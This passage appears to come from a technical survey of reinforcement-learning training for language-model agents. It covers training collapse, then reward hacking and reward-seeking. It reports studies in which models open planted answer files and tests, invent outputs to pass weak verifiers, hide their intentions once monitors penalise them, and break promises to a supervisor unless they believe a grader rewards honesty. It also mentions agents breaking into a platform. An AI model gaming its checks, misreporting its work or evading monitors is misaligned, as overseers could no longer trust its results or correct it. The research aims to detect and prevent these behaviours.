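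- The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task usually fell first. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the standard deviation dropped sharply at step 40, while performance was still near its best, and the mean reward collapsed at step 90. In the bandit, the spread reached its low point around step 70 and the reward peaked at step 120.
- Entropy fell steadily in healthy runs. Sudden rises or swings often accompanied degraded reasoning.
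- Spikes in the size of the gradient came last, at step 90 in Frozen Lake, 110 in Sokoban and 170 in the bandit. After a spike, recovery was unlikely.

In Sokoban with PPO, the spread and the mean fell together around step 10, so the spread gave no early warning. A narrow spread is also ambiguous without the mean, because it appears both when the agent nearly always fails and when it nearly always succeeds.

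As a remedy, the researchers trained at each update only on the tasks whose attempts varied most in reward. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the attempts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it for the whole run. The filtering helped GRPO less. Their full method, StarPO-S, keeps only 25%, drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model and lets the probability of successful actions rise slightly more in each update.

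A stable run can still produce a weak agent. In Sokoban, StarPO-S reached 20.3%, while supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions from a search program reached 74.6%. In Frozen Lake, StarPO-S reached 21.8% and supervised fine-tuning reached 23%.

### Reasoning that the reward does not check

The RAGEN agents' reasoning also got shorter during training. In Sokoban, it fell from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 updates. An agent trained without reasoning did almost as well there (20.7% compared with 21.5%) and better when the researchers changed the symbols on the grid (26.2% compared with 18.8%). But in the bandit task, reasoning raised success on arms with unfamiliar names from 81% to 100%.

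Some of the remaining reasoning did not match the environment. In one successful Sokoban attempt, the agent stood below the box with walls on both sides. It wrote that it had reached the target on the right and needed to push it. It then tried to move right twice, hitting the wall each time, and moved up once, which happened to push the box level with the target. Two turns later the box was on the target, and the agent earned its reward. Because the reward depended only on the moves and the result, training reinforced the false reasoning along with the moves.

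### Template collapse

Entropy cannot detect every loss of this kind. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning still varies but no longer depends on the task. Let $X$ be everything the model reads before it reasons and $Z$ the reasoning it writes. The total variety of the reasoning has two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the agent's reasoning $Z$ varies when it is given the same input $X$ repeatedly. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much information the reasoning carries about the input.

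| Reasoning | $H(Z)$ | $H(Z \mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings per task, each naming that task's files | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| One wording per task | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Two general wordings, such as "I will inspect the data first", for every task | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| The same sentence every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is template collapse. A developer who monitors only the conditional entropy sees 1 bit, exactly as in the healthy first row.

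The true mutual information is impractical to calculate for long texts, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it from the attempts in a training batch. They take each piece of reasoning and calculate how probable the model would find it after every task in the batch. For $P$ tasks with $G$ attempts each, the estimate per token is

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|}\Big[\log p_\theta(Z_{i,k}\mid X_i) - \log\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j}p_\theta(Z_{i,k}\mid X_j)\Big],$$

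where $Z_{i,k}$ is the reasoning in attempt $k$ at task $i$. If the reasoning is equally probable after every task, the two terms cancel. A simpler version, retrieval accuracy, counts how often the reasoning is most probable after the task it came from. With 64 tasks, an agent that ignores its input would score about 1.6%.

In runs with a 3B model, the mutual information measure fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy went with slightly worse performance. Format checks could not replace the mutual information measure, because some runs had nearly perfect formatting and very low mutual information.

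A correlation of 0.39 is modest, however, and some of the paper's runs don't fit the trend. In Sokoban, filtering the training tasks by output length gave a retrieval accuracy of 0.91, but the agent solved at most 16% of the puzzles and training collapsed. Another filter gave a retrieval accuracy of only 0.36, yet the agent solved 45%. Retrieval accuracy measures dependence on the input, not correctness, so an agent that names the right log file but misreads its contents can still score well. A sudden fall in retrieval accuracy is a good reason to read the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't prove that training has failed.

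### Why weak reward differences could erase the input

Wang, Gui and colleagues explain template collapse through the ratio of signal to noise in each update. The part of the gradient that comes from the reward has a limit,

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)$ is the variance of the rewards for task $x$ and $C$ depends on the policy. When all attempts earn similar rewards, this part becomes small. The penalty for drifting from the reference model and the entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping probabilities spread out, do not become smaller with it. They act in the same way on every task, so the agent could learn general phrases that satisfy them.

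GRPO enlarges meaningless differences when rewards are nearly equal, because it divides by their standard deviation. If seven attempts receive a reward of 0.500 and one receives 0.501, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had succeeded and the other seven had failed.

To test the effect of reward variance directly, the researchers divided the Sokoban tasks in each update into quarters by variance and trained a separate agent on each quarter. The agents learned less from low-variance tasks. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, they solved 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% of the puzzles, and the mutual-information measure fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

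It is less clear that the penalty and the bonus cause the collapse. In one comparison, mutual information stayed stable when either was added, but it should have fallen if they were the cause. The paper also proves that a policy very close to the reference model must have similar mutual information, so a strong penalty should keep mutual information near the reference model's level.

The proposed filter ranks the tasks in each update by reward variance and trains on the smallest set that accounts for, for example, 90% of the total variance. The table shows the highest success rates (%) reached in training without and with the filter. These versions of Frozen Lake are much easier than RAGEN's, since 98% of moves go as intended.

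| Model and method | Sokoban | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, PPO | 3.3 → 26.2 | 19.5 → 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PPO | 24.4 → 43.2 | 84.6 → 84.4 |

The filter helped a great deal in Sokoban but little in Frozen Lake. A 14B model also gained 4.6 points in Sokoban. Each update took 26% to 41% less time because the filter left fewer attempts to train on.

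A separate team, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), tested both RAGEN filters on real software repairs in *EvoTrainer*. GRPO with a raised clipping limit solved 25.5% of the tasks with a 4B model and 32.8% with a 9B model. The shares solved were 29.9% and 32.9% with the filter from RAGEN, and 30.0% and 35.7% with the one from RAGEN-2. Each result comes from a single training run, but the benefit does not seem to be limited to puzzles.

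### Empty and malformed turns

Collapse can also begin when an agent reads tool output that is unlike most of the text it learned from. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained 7B and 32B models to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter. Training was stable with one turn but not with several. After reading the interpreter's output, the model more often chooses tokens to which it assigns very low probability. Those tokens become part of the history for the next turn, so the problem grows until the output makes no sense.

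Unlikely tokens cause large updates. The gradient on the model's raw scores for one token is proportional to

$$\rho\,|\hat A|\,\sqrt{1 - 2p_c + \textstyle\sum_j p_j^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the probability ratio, $p_c$ the probability of the chosen token and $p_j$ the probability of each token in the vocabulary. For a token with probability 0.9, the square root is about 0.1. If the model gives 0.95 to one token but happens to choose another with probability 0.001, it is about 1.4. The ratio can make this much worse. In a failed attempt, clipping does not limit a ratio that has risen, so a token whose probability has gone from 0.0001 to 0.002 multiplies the gradient by 20.

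Xue and colleagues look for "void turns", which contain neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, and exclude every attempt containing one from the update. With this filter, the 7B model scored 50.5 on the AIME 2024 maths competition, compared with 22.1 for a version that used no tools. Filtering by unlikely tokens or high probability ratios instead did not stop the instability.

In very small models, malformed tool calls can completely replace valid ones. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes a 1.5B model that increasingly opened a tool call and immediately ended its turn, leaving the call empty. The paper concludes that the collapse was not mainly a loss of underlying ability. Supervised fine-tuning on tool use beforehand stabilized the model's training, but a 1.7B model still collapsed occasionally after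 the same fine-tuning.

### A rising score with worsening behaviour

An agent's success rate can rise while its behaviour deteriorates. In EvoTrainer, a language model analyses the training runs of smaller agents and proposes changes to the next run. An audit of one run with a 4B software agent found the following.

| Measure | Earlier | Step 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation score | 29.71% (step 75) | 33.28% |
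| Average number of turns | 36–37 (step 75) | 76.3 |
| Attempts longer than 70 turns | 7.8% (step 0) | 60.7% |
| Degenerate attempts | 23 (step 0) | 194 |

An attempt counted as degenerate if the agent gave up within three turns without editing anything, failed without making any edit, or failed after more than 60 turns. Many attempts were long and achieved nothing, though length alone would not be a bad sign, since hard repairs take time. The score also rose only slightly, by roughly 22 successes in 616 attempts (eight at each of 77 test tasks), and some of those may be luck. Chen and colleagues rejected this version of the agent and continued from another.

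Their attempt to shorten the agent's work led to a different collapse. They multiplied the reward for correctness by

$$1 - 0.3 \times \frac{\text{turns used}}{\text{turn limit}}.$$

In one version, the average number of turns fell from 36.5 to 1.0 over 175 updates, and the success rate fell from 24.7% to zero. The partial credit explains why. By the end, the agent solved nothing but still earned an average of 0.91 for correctness, presumably because most tests already passed on the unrepaired code. A perfect repair that used half the turns would have earned only 0.85. A control run with the same partial credit but no multiplier did not collapse to single turns.

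By the end, the attempts in nearly every group received the same reward, so the spread of rewards within groups would have revealed this collapse. The average correctness reward rose from 0.83 to 0.91, so it would not have shown the problem.

### What filtering discards

Filtering out tasks on which every attempt earns the same reward removes little training signal, because those attempts have zero advantage. If the agent later starts to fail a task it had mastered, the rewards vary again and the filter readmits the task, provided the agent still attempts it.

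A stricter filter can remove useful attempts. Suppose an update covers eight tasks with eight attempts each. The agent solves four tasks half the time, one task once, two tasks never and one task always. The first four tasks have a variance of 0.25 each, and the fifth has 0.11. RAGEN-2's filter discards the fifth because the first four account for just over 90% of the total variance. This removes the only success on a task the agent is just beginning to solve. GRPO would have given that success a large advantage. Wang, Gui and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive filtering may narrow exploration.

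The filter also can't separate reward variance caused by luck from variance that shows which actions were better. In Frozen Lake, an agent that plays equally well in every attempt can still get different rewards because it slips at random on the ice. The filter's advantage disappeared there once 80% or more of the moves were random. The researchers suggest checking beforehand how much the reward variance differs between tasks. In the three settings behind this suggestion, filtering helped where the standard deviation of these variances was larger than their mean, but lowered success by 5 points where it was only a third of the mean.

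SimpleTIR's filter removes whole attempts, including any good steps before the void turn. This protects those steps from an undeserved penalty, but the agent also gets no direct penalty for the void turn. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) discard less when they train coding agents. They exclude attempts that failed because the software around the agent crashed, but keep those the agent itself left unfinished, so it can still learn from its own failures.

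Instead of filtering, *Long-MDR* goes back to the last model saved before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. The researchers do not use the stronger bonus from the start because the agent already explores plenty early in training, and more randomness could stop it from building on its first successes. This remedy suits an agent that has become too certain, but entropy may not fall in template collapse, so a trigger based on entropy alone could miss it.

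## Reward hacking and reward-seeking

An agent can score well on every measure its developer tracks and still not do the task. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Reward-seeking means choosing behaviour because the model predicts that its grader will reward it. The grader may be a verifier in training, a test, or a monitor after release. Neither term implies the other, because reward hacking is a kind of behaviour and reward-seeking is a reason for choosing one.

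### A boat that never finished its race

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a video game about boat racing. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way, so even a correctly counted score is a poor measure of racing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

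Reward hacking differs from an honest mistake and from a verifier error. Suppose the hidden tests in the log-counting task check only that the file has seven rows.

| Event | What the agent does | What the tests do |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Uses plain `grep`, gets two counts wrong and writes only six rows | Reject the file |
| Verifier error | Uses plain `grep`, gets two counts wrong and writes seven rows | Accept the file |
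| Reward hacking | Writes seven invented numbers without opening a log, because such files have passed before | Accept the file |

The last two rows involve the same flaw in the tests, but only the hacking agent acts as it does because of that flaw. Training can turn the other agent into a hacking one, since an agent whose wrong counts keep passing may stop making any effort to read the logs correctly. A verifier's error rate therefore indicates how much opportunity there is for hacking, but not how much hacking occurs.

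### Hacking with and without seeking

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that all four combinations of hacking and seeking are possible. Applied to the log-counting agent, they look like this:

| | Does not consider the grader | Acts on what it expects the grader to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task as intended | Uses `zgrep` because the user wants the error counts | Thinks about inventing the counts, expects the grader to notice, and uses `zgrep` |
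| Hacks the reward | Invents the counts out of habit, because this passed in training | Works out that the tests only check for seven rows, and invents the counts |

The boat hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of a grader.

A developer can find reward hacking by comparing the result with the task. Reward-seeking is harder to find because an agent that expects careful grading produces the same correct file as one that simply does the task. The two behave differently only when they believe the grader is absent or easy to fool. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Meinke considers this a case of reward-seeking, since training had surely never rewarded such a break-in.

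### How a hack spreads during training

GRPO reinforces a hack that passes the check just as strongly as it reinforces a real solution. Once all eight attempts at the log-counting task in a group pass with invented numbers, they all receive the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to return to reading the logs.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a reward hack that arose in training. The models had to find a general logical rule behind a set of examples, but the verifier checked only whether the answer classified those examples correctly. Models trained on this reward stopped looking for rules and instead listed each example's label, which passes the check but is useless for new examples.

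In large training runs, people cannot read enough attempts to notice every such habit. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, 2026) describes training two models with 310 billion and 1.02 trillion parameters. Each update used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. Xiaomi reports a "multi-layer defense against reward hacking". It also has a grader examine how each attempt solved its task, so that attempts that pass the tests don't all get the same reward. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the reinforcement-learning cost for the larger model.

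Suppose two of eight attempts count the errors properly, four invent the numbers and two crash. Tests that check only for seven rows pass six attempts, so the real and the invented files each get +0.58. If a grader recognises the invented files and scores them 0, the real ones get +1.73 and the invented ones −0.58, so training now discourages inventing the numbers instead of reinforcing it. However, the grader is also a model, and an agent may learn to produce work that only looks careful.

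### Counting hacks by planting shortcuts

Researchers usually look for reward hacking by having people or language models read transcripts, which is slow or unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) instead planted shortcuts in text games so that a program could record when an agent used one. The agent could play as usual or explore a simulated file system. Some games had a hidden file containing the answer, and others had an exploitable bug in their visible source code. In two-player games, the agent could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

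They tested 12 models on 21 games, with five sequences of three consecutive games each. On average, models used a shortcut at least once in 17.2% of sequences, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The type of shortcut mattered even more:

| Shortcut | Average share of sequences |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a bug | 34.8% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| Opening the hidden answer | 12.7% |
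| Inserting text for the opponent | 3.8% |

How often a model took one shortcut poorly predicted how often it took another. GLM-5.1, for example, read the opponent's instructions in 60% of sequences but inserted text in only 5.7%.

In separate experiments with five models, most hacked more as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Forbidding hacking reduced it in every model but didn't eliminate it. Pressure had little effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even hacked less when told they would be replaced if they lost.

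Three models also played ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of the earlier games. They often needed several games to find the file with the hidden answer. After a first hack, they almost always hacked again, which the paper calls "addictive". A simpler explanation is that an agent that has found the file no longer has to search for it. Moving the file after the first hack would help show whether the agent had become more willing to cheat or had only learned where to look.

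### The same test on terminal tasks

Games differ greatly from the work agents do for users, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The folder contained the reference solution and the tests, as if someone had left them there by accident, and monitoring software recorded every access to those files. Five agents attempted each task under five prompts, ranging from one with no warning to one that named the folder and forbade reading it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent opened or changed the planted files.

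| Model | No warning | Warning of a vulnerability | Warning of an information leak | Ban on solution and test files | Ban on the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

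Roth et al. consider the general warning of a vulnerability the most realistic prompt, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but can't list flaws nobody has found. That warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose by 12 points, about 1.6 standard errors, so the increase may be chance. The evidence is much clearer that the warning did not lower Gemini's rate.

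The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds, since an agent may find a shortcut that nobody planted. But opening a file is not always a hack. A README in the folder explains what the solutions and tests are for and, in the version printed in the paper, does not forbid opening them, so an agent without a warning could reasonably treat them as part of the material it was given. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 relied on the tests, told the user and offered to redo the task without them. The runs with a warning are better evidence of hacking, because the agent had at least some notice that the task contained an unintended route.

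Even a precise ban was open to interpretation. In one run, GLM-5.2 considered whether it was still allowed to run the files it had been banned from reading. Agents hacked more on tasks that took longer to solve. Under the general warning, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the attempt, so agents often did not wait for honest methods to fail.

The four models other than Gemini hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written task, but none hacked more than 2% on EvilGenie, another test of hacking by agents. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often of the four but hacked least on ImpossibleBench. A model's hacking rate therefore means little unless readers also know the kind of shortcut and the instructions.

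### Repairing exploitable environments

Accidental shortcuts are also common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) includes an audit of 1,860 terminal tasks from five collections. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were told to pass each task's verifier without solving the task. They could not see the verifier's code, yet at least one model succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%.

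A model judge classified 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks rather than real solutions, and a manual check of the first 49 affected environments found no false alarms. The 22% is the share of tasks that these three models could exploit when told to try, so it does not estimate how often agents exploit tasks unprompted. A stronger attacker might exploit more tasks.

A repaired verifier has to reject the shortcut but still accept valid solutions. In the log-counting task, the tests should compare all seven counts with the correct ones instead of checking for seven rows. The developer can then confirm that the tests reject a file of invented counts, accept the reference solution, and accept a different valid method, such as unpacking the compressed logs before using `grep`. The last check is important because stricter verifiers often reject correct work. If an agent could copy the tests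 or the solution, the developer should also keep them outside its container until the attempt ends.

People who use a benchmark can help find its flaws. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, revised 28 of its 89 tasks after a community review. But one audit is not enough for a training environment, because the agent keeps changing and may later find exploits that the auditors missed.

Fixing the tests doesn't by itself fix an agent that has already trained on them. Further training can correct the agent if some of its attempts still read the logs, because the corrected reward will favour those. But if every attempt invents the numbers, all of them will now fail, every advantage will be zero and the agent will keep inventing numbers. The developer then has to return to a model saved before the hack took over, or find another way to make the agent read the logs in some attempts.

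### Character training does not prevent hacking

A developer could also try to teach the model not to exploit flaws even when doing so earns more reward. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. They gave it a "constitution" of five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They trained the model on documents about the rules, then on example answers that followed them, and finally with reinforcement learning in which a model judge rewarded compliance.

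The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded hacking, and tested it on ImpossibleBench. Without character training, the model's hacking rate on one set of programming problems rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution during this stage did not reduce hacking, and including reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference.

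Some of the effect of character training survived after the models learned to hack in coding environments. The character-trained models still hacked less than the original model on School of Reward Hacks, which instead uses short writing and other text tasks whose prompts reveal an exploitable scoring rule.

But even before any training that rewarded hacking, the character-trained models hacked about as often as the original on ImpossibleBench's software-repair tasks, so character training had produced little resistance in coding. The experiment therefore shows that this form of character training failed to protect a 20B model in coding. A method that first lowered hacking in coding would better test whether such resistance can last.

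Monitors also flagged a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks. A parallel experiment may help explain this. When Khursheed and his co-authors rewarded harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply before 92% of those answers, compared with 34% for the original model. Training a model to break a rule it has learned may therefore also teach it to make excuses for breaking it.

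Monitors that read a model's reasoning can help detect reward hacking, as long as developers don't use their output as a reward. Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier work in which reading the reasoning caught far more hacks than watching the actions alone. But when training penalised whatever the monitor flagged, the models learned to hide their intentions.

### Wider misbehaviour after hacking

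MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained in coding environments that rewarded hacking also misbehaved on prompts unlike those in its training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model may learn to treat a grader's approval as separate from doing the task well, and carry this over to other situations.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* looked for the same effect in open models and found it in some runs, including one with a 7B Olmo model. The models had learned about the hacks either from their prompts or from training documents. The most serious individual examples of misbehaviour came from the prompted models, but some of the document-trained ones misbehaved more often overall. Misbehaviour was also more common in runs where the model reasoned about the hack, so the number of hacks alone does not determine how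 broadly a model misbehaves.

Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits the hack, is a partial remedy. The model can then earn the reward without disobeying its instructions, so it is less likely to learn that disobedience is rewarded. Later studies found that the method can still have unwanted side effects, and that training a model on documents that describe hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misbehaviour once the model actually learned to hack.

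### How to measure reward-seeking

A model's reasoning sometimes reveals reward-seeking directly. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers. A training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 reasons about the grader and answers 4.

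Counting only the transcripts that mention the grader would miss some cases of reward-seeking. On tests designed to provoke this behaviour, two saved versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because a model may recognise the test. Some models chose the user's side and explained that graders would reward this.

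The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), therefore changes what the model believes. The team from Apollo Research and OpenAI generated thousands of articles, memos and transcripts about a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while the company's leadership prefers ordinary loops. One copy of the model trains on these documents and another on a version with the preferences swapped. The documents describe what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so that the models have no behaviour to imitate.

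The two parties must have opposing preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models assumed that the others shared it, so a model that used list comprehensions could have been trying to please its users.

Let $p$ be the share of programs with a certain feature, such as list comprehensions, when the model believes that the grader prefers it and the other party prefers the opposite. Let $q$ be the share when the preferences are swapped. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by the difference in log-odds,

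$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If the model ignores both parties or gives them equal weight, the two rates are the same and the gap is zero. A positive gap means the model gives the grader more weight. Log-odds make changes near 0% or 100% count for more, since a rate already at 95% has little room to rise.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the trained preference for users was weak.

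The method also measured a larger average gap in favour of the grader in versions of two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained to reward hack. The gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from a reinforcement-learning run for capability, with no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and both directions. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing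 documents.

The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two. Because quotation marks and loops matter little in themselves, the researchers repeated the test for honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The log-odds gaps are calculated using the formula above.

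| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Its 87% rate of breaking its promise was about the same as before it read any documents, but believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise. A similar gap appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

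These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The result is still a problem for safety testing, because a model that keeps promises because it expects a grader to reward honesty will pass an honesty test but may behave differently when it expects no such reward. Training against the bad behaviour may only teach the model more about what graders check.

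It is less clear what such a model ultimately pursues. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other goal. One writer on the Alignment Forum page of *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* doubts that o3 would take control of its own reward signal if it could. In this writer's view, o3 in certain coding situations tries to "solve the task" regardless of the consequences. This tendency could still make further reinforcement learning dangerous, but it is narrower than a general pursuit of reward.

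Højmark and colleagues summarise evidence from Anthropic's models that concerns awareness of graders more than reward-seeking. A monitor that reads internal activity found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

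### A replication that found no effect

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a fixed rule or program checks each answer. The increase in reward-seeking did not appear.

One explanation is that Olmo's reinforcement learning may make the model concentrate on ways of reasoning that pass the verifier, without giving it a broader aim. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which looked for power-seeking tendencies in the 7B Olmo model, describes this training as a constrained stage that follows two rounds of other fine-tuning.

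Olmo seems to become more aware of tests during training. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3* reports that about three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled how often a 32B version mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. If the failed replication is right, a model can notice tests more often without siding more with the grader.

The method may also have missed an effect that was there. Højmark and colleagues expect larger models to have a clearer concept of a grader, and even their own models did not always recall the documents when writing code. The replication trained small add-on modules called adapters, while the o3 experiment changed all the model's weights. Adapters alone can't explain why the replication didn't find the effect, because the method detected reward-seeking in gpt-oss-120b with adapters.

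A useful control would be to train a copy of Olmo to please its grader and check whether the method detects the change. If it does, the failed replication is good evidence that Olmo's reinforcement learning didn't cause reward-seeking; otherwise, it is weak evidence. Either way, the increase in o3 comes from a single training run, and Kimi K2.5's gap of only 2 points before hacking training also suggests that models differ widely.

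### Why training might favour reward-seeking

On December 3, 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to replace verbal arguments about these pressures with testable quantities. The paper, whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, reports that the framework held in experiments with several reinforcement-learning setups.

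*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ measure how strongly an attempt shows a trait, and let $w$ be the attempt's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average strength of the trait then changes by

$$\Delta \bar s = \mathrm{Cov}(w, s) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta s].$$

The covariance, or selection term, is positive if training makes attempts with the trait more likely. The other term, transmission, measures changes in the trait score of the same attempt. It is zero for traits visible in the transcript, because the text stays the same. It may not be zero for a feature inside the network, which can respond differently to the same text after training.

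Suppose an agent reasons about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and succeeds in half of those and a quarter of the others. In 100 attempts, it has 10 successes with this reasoning and 20 without. If it then trains only on its successes and learns to reason about the grader as often as they do, the share of attempts with grader reasoning rises from 20% to 33%. This increase of 0.13 equals the covariance between grader reasoning and success (0.04) divided by the overall success rate (0.30).

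Training would make reasoning about the grader more common even if it didn't cause the successes and simply occurred more often in longer, more careful attempts. A developer who wants to stop it from spreading would need to know whether it causes them, because repairing the verifier helps if the reasoning leads to hacks that pass, but not if it merely accompanies good work.

*Trait Hitchhiking* tested the equation on features inside a model during 20 updates of GRPO on school maths problems. The researchers fixed the part of the network that computes these features, so that only selection could change their average. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but the size and course of the change varied. These findings are more informative than confirming the equation, which is an identity and holds for any change if both terms are measured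 exactly. The equation cannot predict how common a trait will be much later, because the covariance changes as the model learns.

Varied training may favour reward-seeking in particular. Trait Selection Decomposition predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

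A small calculation shows how this can happen. Ordinary behaviour starts with a weight of 1, a shortcut that works in only one environment with 0.1, and reward-seeking with 0.0001. Each update that rewards a strategy multiplies its weight by 1.1. After 100 updates in a single environment, the shortcut has a weight of about 1,378 and reward-seeking has 1.4, so the agent nearly always uses the shortcut. If the same 100 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each with a different shortcut, each shortcut is rewarded only ten times and reaches 0.26. Reward-seeking is rewarded all 100 times, so it again reaches 1.4 and becomes the most common strategy.

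The example assumes that reward-seeking works equally well in every environment and that training does not strengthen honest work. In practice, the ability to do tasks properly also carries over between environments, and varied training should strengthen it. Varied training therefore favours reward-seeking over narrow tricks, but favours it over honest work only if the graders reward something that honest work does not provide.

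## Finding out why an agent failed

Warning signs such as falling reward variance are measured across many attempts, so they can show that a training run is going wrong but not why a particular attempt failed. Diagnosis, also called failure attribution, is the search for the step that caused a single failure and the reason for it. Credit assignment also traces results to steps, but only to update the model's weights. A diagnosis may lead a developer to repair the tests or tools instead of changing the agent.

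### The first error, the decisive error and the symptom

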